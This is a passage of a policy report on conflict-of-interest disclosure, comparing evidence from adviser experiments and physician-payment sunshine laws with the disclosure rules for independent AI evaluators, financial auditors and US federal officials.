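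Whether a duty to declare conflicts reduces total error depends partly on how much declaring them increases bias. Declaring the conflict multiplied the advisers' exaggeration by about 2.1 in the coin-jar experiment and 1.6 in the house experiment. In the earlier example of six evaluators with shares, a declaration added only 2 points to a bias of 10, so the duty reduced the total error once two of them sold. Three would have to sell if the increase matched the house experiment, and four if it matched the coin-jar experiment. The increase is probably smaller for a published evaluation that others can check.

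## Whether compulsory disclosure changes what people do

Premise 5 of the case for disclosure is that the duty to disclose deters people from taking on or keeping harmful ties. Three or four of the six evaluators with shares would have to sell them to offset the extra exaggeration seen in the house-price and coin-jar experiments. Those experiments could not test whether people would sell, because the advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest.

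### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments, two of which let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled. Clients saw only nine of the dots, and earned $5 if they estimated the number of filled dots to within 10. In the first experiment, which gave advisers no choice, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

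In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose to earn $5 if the client's guess was accurate, or accept a conflict of interest and earn $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. About half knew that the client would learn which they had chosen. The third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers and added a group who could decide whether to tell the client.

| | Second experiment: no disclosure | Second experiment: compulsory | Third experiment: no disclosure | Third experiment: compulsory | Third experiment: voluntary |
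|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average advice, in dots above the true number | 62 | 8 | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Clients who were accurate | 14% | 35% | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Clients' average pay | $0.71 | $1.73 | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Compulsory disclosure cut the share of advisers who accepted the conflict by about half in the second experiment and 60% in the third. If evaluators reacted the same way, three or four of the six would sell their shares, which is roughly the number needed. The advisers who accepted the conflict gave no worse advice when they had to disclose it. In the third experiment, their advice was 146 dots too high with compulsory disclosure and 144 without disclosure. But only 31 advisers in the two experiments accepted a conflict they had to disclose, so a moderate increase in bias could have gone unnoticed.

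Some advisers gave up money to avoid the conflict of interest. In the second experiment, those who accepted the conflict earned $3.33 on average and those who refused it earned $1.79. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons. But giving up $1.54 is much easier than giving up shares worth a million dollars that may double in value.

Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters people more when the temptation is larger, because a doctor would be far more embarrassed to declare a paid holiday than a free pen. That may be true of gifts, but it is doubtful for large sums. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, respondents trusted the recipient of a fee only slightly less when the fee was 100 times as large.

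Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure in the third experiment. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so, and 55% of those who accepted it disclosed it. But the experimenters told clients whenever an adviser chose to say nothing, and advisers knew this. Outside the experiment, people often don't notice when someone has disclosed nothing. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films withheld from critics earn more than films that critics have panned, because some of the audience doesn't take the lack of reviews as a bad sign. Similarly, few readers would have noticed that some former OpenAI employees never posted a statement about their exit agreements.

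### State laws on payments to doctors

Researchers have looked for a deterrent effect of disclosure in doctors' prescriptions. Makers of generic drugs rarely pay doctors, so if a disclosure law weakens the influence of payments, doctors should prescribe fewer branded drugs.

Maine and West Virginia had disclosure laws from 2004. In a 2012 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and her colleagues compared prescribing in Maine with that in New Hampshire and Rhode Island, and prescribing in West Virginia with that in Kentucky and Delaware. They looked at statins, which lower cholesterol, and a common class of antidepressants. Reports of the results differ. *Early sunshine laws show little effect on prescribing* (O'Reilly, 2012) reported that prescribing of the branded antidepressants was 3.7 percentage points higher in Maine than in New Hampshire and less than one point lower than in Rhode Island. Psychiatric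 News reported that branded prescriptions in Maine fell by 0.8% to 5.3% relative to the other two states, an effect the researchers considered "negligible", and that West Virginia showed no significant difference.

Daniel Carlat, a psychiatrist who ran a project supporting disclosure, told O'Reilly that these laws were too weak to be a fair test of disclosure. West Virginia published only totals, not what each doctor had received, and Maine released its data only to people who asked in writing. Doctors in either state had little reason to worry about what patients or colleagues might read.

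Massachusetts went further in 2009 and put payments to named doctors in a searchable public database. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims to compare doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. Prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell in Massachusetts relative to the other states.

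It is unclear how much compulsory disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors reduces prescriptions of branded statins. Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020) gives the fall as 46% to 54%, but *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same study's estimate as 11%. The difference may be due to a statistical adjustment. Many doctors prescribe no branded statins in a given month, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added one to every monthly count before taking logarithms. If a doctor goes from 0.4 prescriptions a month to 0.3, the fall is 25%, but after adding one to both numbers, the fall is from 1.4 to 1.3, or only 7%.

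Chao and Larkin (2023), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives*, also found a fall in Massachusetts, using four years of monthly prescriptions by 5,312 doctors there and in other states. Li and colleagues give Chao and Larkin's estimate as 6.4%. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the law had less effect on drugs on sale for a year or less. If companies' visits to doctors mainly spread information, these new drugs should have lost the most. The smaller effect on them therefore suggests that the payments did more than inform doctors.

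Neither study can show that disclosure caused the fall, because the Massachusetts law also banned gifts to doctors and restricted meals. Doctors who no longer get free dinners from a company may prescribe less of its drug even without disclosure. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier research by King and Bearman in which gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

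### The national law

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which created Open Payments, is a better test because it required disclosure without banning gifts. Massachusetts and Vermont already had their own disclosure laws, so doctors there can serve as a comparison group. Li and colleagues followed 1,249 doctors in the border counties between those two states and New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island from 2011 to 2015. After companies had to start reporting payments in August 2013, new prescriptions for branded statins fell by 7% in the three states new to disclosure, relative to Massachusetts and Vermont. The estimate uses the same adjustment as the Massachusetts study, but a different statistical model gave Li and colleagues similar results.

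After the law, branded statin prescriptions fell by 15% among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had previously cost the most, but hardly changed among other doctors.

Branded prescriptions had already fallen by 11% by August 2014, the month before companies' payments to doctors were published online, and they changed little afterwards. Patients looking up their doctors therefore can't explain the drop. Doctors may have become more careful because they expected people to look up their payments, or companies may have started paying them less. Li and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no record of what each doctor received before the law.

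The main weakness of this study is that the two groups may not have been comparable. Their prescribing moved in parallel in 2011, but doctors in the states new to disclosure wrote about four times as many new branded statin prescriptions as the other group. A fall in prescriptions also does not prove that patients benefited. Prescriptions for generic statins did not rise to replace the branded ones, so some people may have gone without a drug they needed.

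A larger study found almost no effect. In 2021 Open Payments began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with doctors, whose rules had not changed, using data on 1.25 million clinicians. The generic share of prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more among the newly covered clinicians than among doctors (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27). About 13% of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions were for branded drugs, so this is a fall of less than 2% in their branded prescribing.

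The change came during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected the two groups differently. Their prescribing had also already been on slightly different trends, which the researchers tried to correct for. There was also less to deter, since nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took payments received about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for doctors. Nadeem and colleagues did not look separately at those who received the most, although in the statin study the effect was concentrated in a minority of doctors.

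### What the companies did

If compulsory disclosure deters people, payments should also fall. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, examined meals and travel paid for by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019. They compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with four neighbouring states each. After the national law, the average number of doctors receiving meals fell by nearly 900 a year in both sets of neighbours, relative to the state that already had a law. Travel payments did not change significantly.

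Each of these comparisons uses only 16 yearly observations, and the figures from before and after the law come from different databases. The earlier figures exist only because legal settlements had already forced the companies to publish what they paid. The study therefore compares one form of disclosure with another, and could understate the effect of moving from secrecy to disclosure.

In their 2025 study, the same researchers asked whether stricter state laws had worked better. Travel payments in Maryland, which had no disclosure law of its own, fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts once the national law arrived. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the Massachusetts law had already been holding such payments down, and that weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia had done little. The evidence for this difference between the laws is thin, because each comparison covers two states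 over four years. The estimate for Minnesota, about 51%, was larger than that for Massachusetts but was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Companies can also use the published data. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) studied how payments changed when disclosure spread from a few states to all 50. According to Fuqua School of Business' *What Happens When Drug Company Payments to Doctors Go Public?*, payments did not fall under the law, but companies learned to optimise them. Each company could now see which doctors its rivals were paying and how much. Manchanda told Medical Xpress (2019) that companies seemed to move money from less loyal doctors to more loyal ones. If this inference from the pattern of payments is right, disclosure may have strengthened the closest ties.

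### Trust in doctors who took nothing

For *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed American adults in September 2014, when Open Payments went online, and again two years later. They analysed responses from 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor. The comparison group was the 144 who lived in Massachusetts, Minnesota or Vermont, where disclosure was not new.

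Trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison group, on a scale from 5 to 25 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.79). That was 2.7% of the starting average of 20.5. Trust in the medical profession started at about 15 and fell by 0.35 points.

Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken payments, so the fall in trust can hardly have been limited to doctors who took them. Kanter and colleagues did not, however, match respondents' doctors to payment records. They suspect that news coverage of the largest payments made patients warier of doctors in general. The median total paid to a doctor in 2015 was only $201.

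Some of this lost trust may have been justified. An earlier study found that about 65% of patients saw a doctor who received payments, so a patient who had assumed that hardly any doctors did was right to become more cautious. But the other 35% of patients lost trust in doctors who had received no payments. The main weakness of the study by Kanter and colleagues is its small comparison group, since anything else that changed opinions in those three states could have affected the result. The fall in trust was also not statistically significant when they looked only at the Northeast.

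People who knew that their doctor took no payments trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than people who didn't know whether theirs did. The first group was small and may have been made up of unusual patients. Still, the result fits the behaviour of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers, who were all keen to announce that they had no conflict. An evaluator without ties to AI companies would do well to say so in each report, especially after a scandal about someone else's shareholdings.

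### Why the effects differ

Disclosure had the strongest effects where people could easily avoid the tie. Advisers in the later dot experiments chose how to be paid before doing anything else, and a doctor can turn down lunch without giving up anything he already has. In the first dot experiment, where advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure only made their advice worse.

The payer's response can strengthen or cancel the effect of disclosure. If a company stops offering meals because it dislikes the publicity, doctors lose that tie whether or not they feel any shame. If it uses the disclosed data to concentrate its money on the doctors it favours, the average doctor has fewer ties but the most biased may have more.

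It also matters whether anyone might look at the disclosures, even if few people do. Fewer than 5% of Americans knew about their doctor's payments or had used the Open Payments website, but the doctors in Li and colleagues' study changed their prescribing before the data were public. They may have been thinking more of journalists, employers and colleagues than of patients. In West Virginia, where nobody could look up an individual doctor, prescribing did not measurably change. José Baselga's payments were on the public record, but he had little reason to fear that a journal would check it.

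### New and existing ties to AI companies

People may read AI evaluators' declarations more closely than those of most doctors. There are far fewer evaluators than doctors, and rival companies, journalists and other researchers have reasons to scrutinise what they declare. But whether a duty to disclose would change evaluators' behaviour depends more on which ties they can still avoid than on how closely their declarations are read.

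A former employee can get rid of shares only when the company or the market allows it. Someone with Anthropic shares under a lock-up agreement cannot sell them yet, so a disclosure duty introduced now might lead to sales only as the lock-ups expire over the coming year. Until then, the holder is in the same position as an adviser who cannot avoid a conflict of interest.

Compulsory disclosure could lead some employees who have not yet signed a non-disparagement clause to refuse. Suppose an engineer leaving an AI company is offered $40,000 in severance pay to sign one. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting a job with an evaluator, which would be worth $200,000 more to her than the alternatives. If having to declare the clause would cut that chance to 20%, signing would cost her $60,000 in expectation, more than the severance pay, so she should refuse. But if the company also threatened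 to cancel $1,000,000 of her vested equity, as OpenAI once threatened to do to departing staff, she would probably sign. A colleague who plans to write software for a bank would probably sign too, because he would not expect to have to declare the clause.

A duty to disclose can't deter people from contracts they have already signed. A signatory can ask the company for a release, but the company decides. Publicity can influence that decision. OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement promises six days after Kelsey Piper's article about them, although lawyers and angry staff may have influenced the company as much as public embarrassment did. Piper's article exposed the company's practice as a whole. A declaration by one evaluator would put much less pressure on the company, and readers might blame the evaluator for the clause instead.

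A company has a reason to drop clauses its former staff would have to declare if it wants them to be employable as evaluators or officials, perhaps because they understand its technology. But a company that would rather keep its best-informed critics out of those jobs has a reason to retain such clauses.

Evaluators can also stop giving advice, an option that Sah and Loewenstein's advisers lacked. If two of the six evaluators with shares left the field instead of selling, the duty would still have removed two biased ratings, but the field would have lost two people who knew how the models were built. The experts with the most valuable shares have the most to lose by selling, and many of them will have gained their experience while earning those shares.

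## What independent AI evaluators have to declare

When evaluators declare a tie to an AI company, they usually follow rules that evaluators wrote. The main set is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its questions don't cover several kinds of tie, though some evaluators declare more than it requires.

### The AEF-1 standard

The Forum published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so an organisation that has to meet the standard also leads the body that sets it. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

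Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several clauses of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Section 2.2 bars the company that provides the system under test from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. AEF-1 also covers shares that a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant owns directly. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy.

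An evaluator that the company controls therefore fails the standard. An evaluator whose staff have weaker ties to the company can apparently meet it by disclosing those ties, and the evaluator's own policy determines who must recuse themselves.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, when AI companies began to promise embedded evaluation. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they admit, or have other significant business with them. They also say evaluators should refuse any reward that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and be open about the terms of the evaluation.

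Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture on the day the letter came out. The two companies were already business partners, having announced plans in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models and sell services based on them. The Forum's condition on other business would seem to rule Accenture out, no matter how openly it declared the partnership, but the letter isn't binding.

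### Evaluators' own policies

Evaluators disagree most about taking money from AI companies. METR accepts none from the companies or their employees. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, because it wants AI evaluation to resemble larger, established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

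Transluce may accept money from AI companies and their staff, but it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, 32% came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations. It had not carried out any paid evaluations when it updated its policy in November 2026. These figures are more useful than a list of donors without amounts, but they count only people who worked for an AI company when they donated. A donation from someone who had left Anthropic a week earlier and kept all her shares would not be included in the 32%.

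The policies also differ on when someone has to stand aside. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Transluce recuses anyone who works for the company or has a "significant financial interest" in it, directly or through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant, but does not define "significant". Its staff must also report other potential conflicts, and Transluce may respond by scrutinising their work more closely. METR tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain. It considers whether a reasonable outsider would still trust the assessment. This test covers more kinds of tie than a rule about shares, but it depends on METR's judgement of what outsiders would think.

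Neither Apollo's published rules nor Transluce's policy mentions non-disparagement clauses. Suppose a former OpenAI engineer owns $1,000,000 of OpenAI shares and has promised not to criticise the company. Apollo would keep her off an evaluation of OpenAI, and Transluce almost certainly would too. If she sold the shares, both recusal rules would no longer apply, but the promise would still bind her. Transluce's general duty to report conflicts should cover the promise, if she realises that it counts as a conflict.

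Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition clearly rules out an engineer with a million dollars in shares. It is less clear whether it rules out an evaluator who owns a little of Anthropic through a pension, as some may now that the company is listed. Transluce's policy sensibly handles this by excluding diversified funds from its definition of "direct equity".

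Financial dependence is harder to judge because it can look different for a whole firm than for one business within it. Even if $1 billion of Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation over five years went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, could depend on that money for much of its growth. A declaration that gives only the firm-wide figure would not show any such dependence.

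METR discloses the most of these evaluators about the contracts behind particular reports. In a note on its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) said that the agreement was unpaid, that it wrote the first draft of the summary, and that Anthropic could review and edit it. METR approved the final version. It based the assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access.

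Anthropic could edit the summary, which isn't surprising because it appeared in Anthropic's own report on the model. Readers know this only because METR told them, and it falls short of the "full editorial control" that the Forum called for 17 days later.

METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to available only to a few staff. The policy covers, among other things, METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies (METR, 2026).

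### Past jobs and job offers

People involved in the Forum's work responded to Bak-Coleman's November essay by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second essay about its loopholes on 3 December.

Some of his complaints are about form. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' conflict of interest policy is about one page long, whereas AEF-1 is 19 pages, and he found nothing in AEF-1 that engages with the research on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 covers operating conditions in general and the independence clauses he quotes are on pages 6 and 7. His objections to what those clauses omit are stronger.

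The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, just finished a consulting contract there, or has an offer to start next month can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals avoid this problem by asking about a fixed period. *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper, and the medical editors' form covers the previous 36 months.

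Bak-Coleman gives three examples. A member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, but the report's checklist does not mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

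None of the three ties was secret. METR disclosed the job talks in the same part of its assessment as the checklist, and Bak-Coleman learned of the other two ties from public web pages. The general clause in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover all three. METR's disclosure is therefore evidence that a conscientious evaluator will report a tie the checklist doesn't cover, and also that the question on the checklist is the wrong one.

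A general clause is a poor substitute for a specific question because people must decide for themselves which of their ties are relevant, and doctors often judged this badly. A better checklist would include a question on whether anyone on the team has worked or consulted for an AI company in the past four years, or has discussed doing so in future.

Evaluators should declare any contract with an AI company that still binds them, however long ago they signed it. Suppose an engineer left OpenAI five years ago after signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and OpenAI has never released her. A form that covered only the past four years would let her leave out both the job and the promise. That limit makes sense for the job, since loyalty probably fades, but the promise still restricts what she can say about the company.

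### Competitors

Section 2.2 bars a company from controlling the organisation that evaluates it, but does not bar the company's rivals from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking that section.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Readers should know about this tie, but it isn't the worst arrangement that AEF-1 permits, since the public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Apollo's ban on outside investments wouldn't have prevented the tie either, because it applies to money from the company an evaluator tests, not from that company's competitors.

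Recusal rules have the same gap for individuals. Under both Apollo's rule and Transluce's minimum rule, an evaluator with $1,000,000 of Anthropic shares could work on an evaluation of OpenAI. If a damaging report led some OpenAI customers to switch to Anthropic, and this raised Anthropic's share price by 1%, she would gain $10,000. Readers who know only that she has "a financial interest in an AI company" may assume that she is too kind to OpenAI, when her shares give her a reason to be harsh.

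The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. The member may then join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could copy this by letting an employee who owns shares in one AI company explain how a rival's monitoring system works, while her colleagues decide how serious its faults are.

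### Family, friends and other evaluators

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an organisation to evaluate it. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal his sister's shares, because she is neither a spouse nor a dependant. The general clause should, but only if he is honest enough to apply it to himself.

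METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic.

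Auditors do face penalties for such relationships. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that two of its partners had grown too close to clients. One had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. But the usual remedy is to replace the people involved rather than disqualify the firm, so Gyges's comparison better supports recusing particular METR staff than recusing all of METR.

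Readers also can't tell from METR's note whether the friendships matter to a given report, because "some staff" could mean one person who had nothing to do with it or the whole team. METR could be more specific without naming anyone's friends. For example, it could write that two of the six people who worked on an assessment have close friends at the company, and that neither wrote the conclusions.

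Ties between evaluators can also matter. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. This tie would matter if Transluce gave a second opinion on one of METR's redacted assessments, though it has little bearing on METR's judgement of Anthropic.

### Future access and donors

An evaluator may soften a report because she wants the company to invite her back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and Gyges makes the related point that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at its discretion. Both are right that disclosure is a weak remedy here, because every evaluator who needs a company's cooperation has this interest. A line admitting it would appear in every report and wouldn't help readers decide which ones to trust less.

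Terms of access vary, and an evaluator could declare them. Suppose one company promises access for two years and can end it early only if the evaluator leaks secrets, while another can end it at any time without giving a reason. An evaluator risks more by criticising the second company, and readers could take that into account. In its letter, the Forum suggests a more direct remedy. It asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, and asks for funding that would continue even after such conclusions.

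Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's percentages and METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees partly address this, but neither covers donors who are outside investors in those companies.

The Forum concedes in its September letter that its list of conditions is incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary". It also wants such conditions to be standardised, codified and enforced, which it can't do by itself.

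### What the law requires

Two American states have passed laws on independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues note that under California's SB 813, an organisation that wants the state's designation has to convince an agency that it is independent. But the designation is optional, so companies can still use an evaluator whose ties the agency would reject.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits but lets each developer hire its own auditor, so the auditor's ties matter more. If a company can pick from ten auditors and its former executives run two of them, it may well pick one of those two. A public declaration would at least let others question the choice.

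Other American measures are proposals or promises. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and ideas from industry. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not give readers a right to know who those evaluators used to work for.

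The European Union has gone further in defining independence. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and asks companies to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. A company doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches early and can't find anyone suitable.

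In July 2026 the European AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office wants evaluators to be free from the AI company's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were broadly positive but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. The office published its views in October and said they may change, so the scores are not yet law.

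A score is more helpful than a bare declaration because someone with expertise decides how much each tie matters, so readers don't have to guess. But if the office published only the total, readers could not tell whether an evaluator had lost points for an old job or for a large contract. Strict scoring could also reduce outside evaluation, because the Code excuses companies that can't find a suitable evaluator, and more companies could argue that they couldn't find one if few evaluators reached the required score.

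### The letter that financial auditors write

American auditors of listed companies have to put their ties in writing. Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises them, works in four steps:

1. Before accepting a new client, the audit firm describes in writing all relationships with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence".
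2. It discusses their possible effects with the company's audit committee, a group of directors.
3. It repeats the description and the discussion at least once a year, and affirms in writing that it is independent.
4. It keeps a record of what it discussed.

Auditors' disclosures are better timed than those in AI evaluation. Directors can turn an auditor down before the work starts, whereas readers learned about the job talks in METR's team when METR published its assessment. Repeating the disclosures every year also reveals ties that begin later.

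Beyond the letter, the rules ban the most serious ties. Under SEC rules, members of the audit team and their spouses and dependants can't own any shares in the client. A former employee of the client may join the audit firm but can't help audit any period in which she worked for the client. An auditor who discusses working for a client must tell her firm at once, and the firm must take her off the audit and review her work. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. Charnock and colleagues also recommend rotating embedded evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with the company.

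The rule on former employees would suit AI evaluators well. A researcher who left OpenAI in March could evaluate a model that OpenAI began to train in June, but not one that she had helped to build. This would keep people from evaluating their own work while leaving more experts available than a ban on all former employees would. The rule on job talks is stricter than what AEF-1 requires, and an AI evaluator could adopt it immediately.

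The auditors' letter goes to the client's directors, and investors learn only that the directors received it. An AI evaluator should publish its letter, because the AI company already knows which evaluators used to work for it, what shares it gave them and what they signed, while readers of the evaluation don't. Auditors can manage with a private letter partly because the bans have already removed the worst ties and a regulator can inspect the firm and fine it for leaving something out. AI evaluators have no such regulator enforcing AEF-1.

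The table compares the rules for individual evaluators and auditors. "General duty" means a broad requirement to report or disclose conflicts could cover the tie without naming it.

| Rules | Equity | Non-disparagement | Confidentiality terms | Past employment | Job offers | Is the declaration public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Yes, including a spouse's or dependant's | General duty | The letter asks for openness about terms | General duty; the checklist asks only about current jobs | General duty | Yes |
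| METR | General duty | General duty | Stated in several reports | General duty | General duty; disclosed in November 2026 | Yes, for conflicts that remain after mitigation |
| Apollo Research | Recusal | Not in its published rules | Some terms public for the OpenAI pilot | Not in its published rules | Not in its published rules | Not in its published rules |
| Transluce | Recusal if "significant", including a spouse's or dependant's | General duty | Refuses funding that gives editorial control | General duty; recusal for current jobs | General duty | Yes, relevant information appears with the results |
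| US financial auditors | Banned for the audit team, spouses and dependants | General duty | General duty | Barred from auditing periods when they worked for the client | Must report talks and leave the audit | No, it goes to the client's audit committee |

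## What government officials have to declare

The law requires officials to declare their ties, and in the United States they can go to prison for working on a matter that affects their shares. A federal official who owns AI company shares therefore faces stricter rules than an evaluator under AEF-1. But neither of the two main US disclosure forms includes a question about promises to stay silent.

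### The two US forms

Senior federal officials, including most political appointees, file Form 278e with their agency. The form comes from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch. Less senior staff file Form 450 if they have discretion over sensitive matters such as contracts, grants or the regulation of companies. Either form is due within 30 days of starting work.

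Completed Form 278e reports are public. The Office of Government Ethics posts some online, and agencies release others on request. The form covers the assets of the official, their spouse and their dependent children, and gives values in broad ranges. An official with $1,000,000 of shares in an AI company would report a value of $500,001 to $1,000,000. The ranges are imprecise, but they distinguish a holding of that size from one worth a few thousand dollars.

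Form 450, by contrast, omits the value of assets, and the public cannot see it, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure*. Which form someone files depends largely on seniority. A citizen may therefore be able to look up the shares held by the director who approved a government evaluation, but not those held by the researcher who ran the tests and had more opportunity to skew the results.

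The public form also covers former employers. New filers must name any non-federal source that paid them more than $5,000 in a calendar year, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e* guide. The reporting period goes back to the start of the calendar year two years earlier. An engineer who left an AI company four years ago and sold all her shares would have nothing to report, even if she had signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

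### Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses

Part 3 of Form 278e, on employment agreements, looks like the natural place to declare such a promise. The regulation behind it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. § 2634.306*, requires officials to give the parties, date and terms of agreements on four subjects:

- a future job
- a leave of absence during government service
- continuing payments from a former employer
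- continuing participation in a former employer's benefit plan

The four subjects that officials must report on do not include promises not to criticise a former employer or to keep its secrets. The Office of Government Ethics' online guide to Part 3 of *OGE Form 278e*, which covers employment agreements, has instructions for 26 kinds of arrangement, including stock options, severance pay and life insurance, but lists neither promise. It directs people with other kinds of agreement to general guidance, but the regulation determines what they must report. An official whose only remaining contract with an AI company is a non-disparagement or confidentiality agreement does not have to report it. Form 450 covers the same four subjects.

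The instructions are less clear when payments depend on a promise not to criticise the company. Suppose an AI company is paying a new official severance in instalments and can stop if she criticises it. She has to report the severance and describe its terms, and the guide suggests wording such as "quarterly payments over two years". The guide doesn't instruct her to add that criticism would end the payments, though a careful official might.

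Equity disclosures have the same problem. The guide includes a question about what will happen to officials' stock options after they leave a company, and one of its model answers is "I will retain my vested stock options." A former OpenAI employee who joined the government in 2023 could have copied that sentence onto the form without mentioning that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the equity of people who refused to sign its exit agreement.

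### The criminal bar

After declaring her interests, an official has to stay out of decisions that affect them. Section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208) makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect her finances. Her spouse's and minor children's interests count as her own, as do those of any company with which she is negotiating for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she broke the law wilfully.

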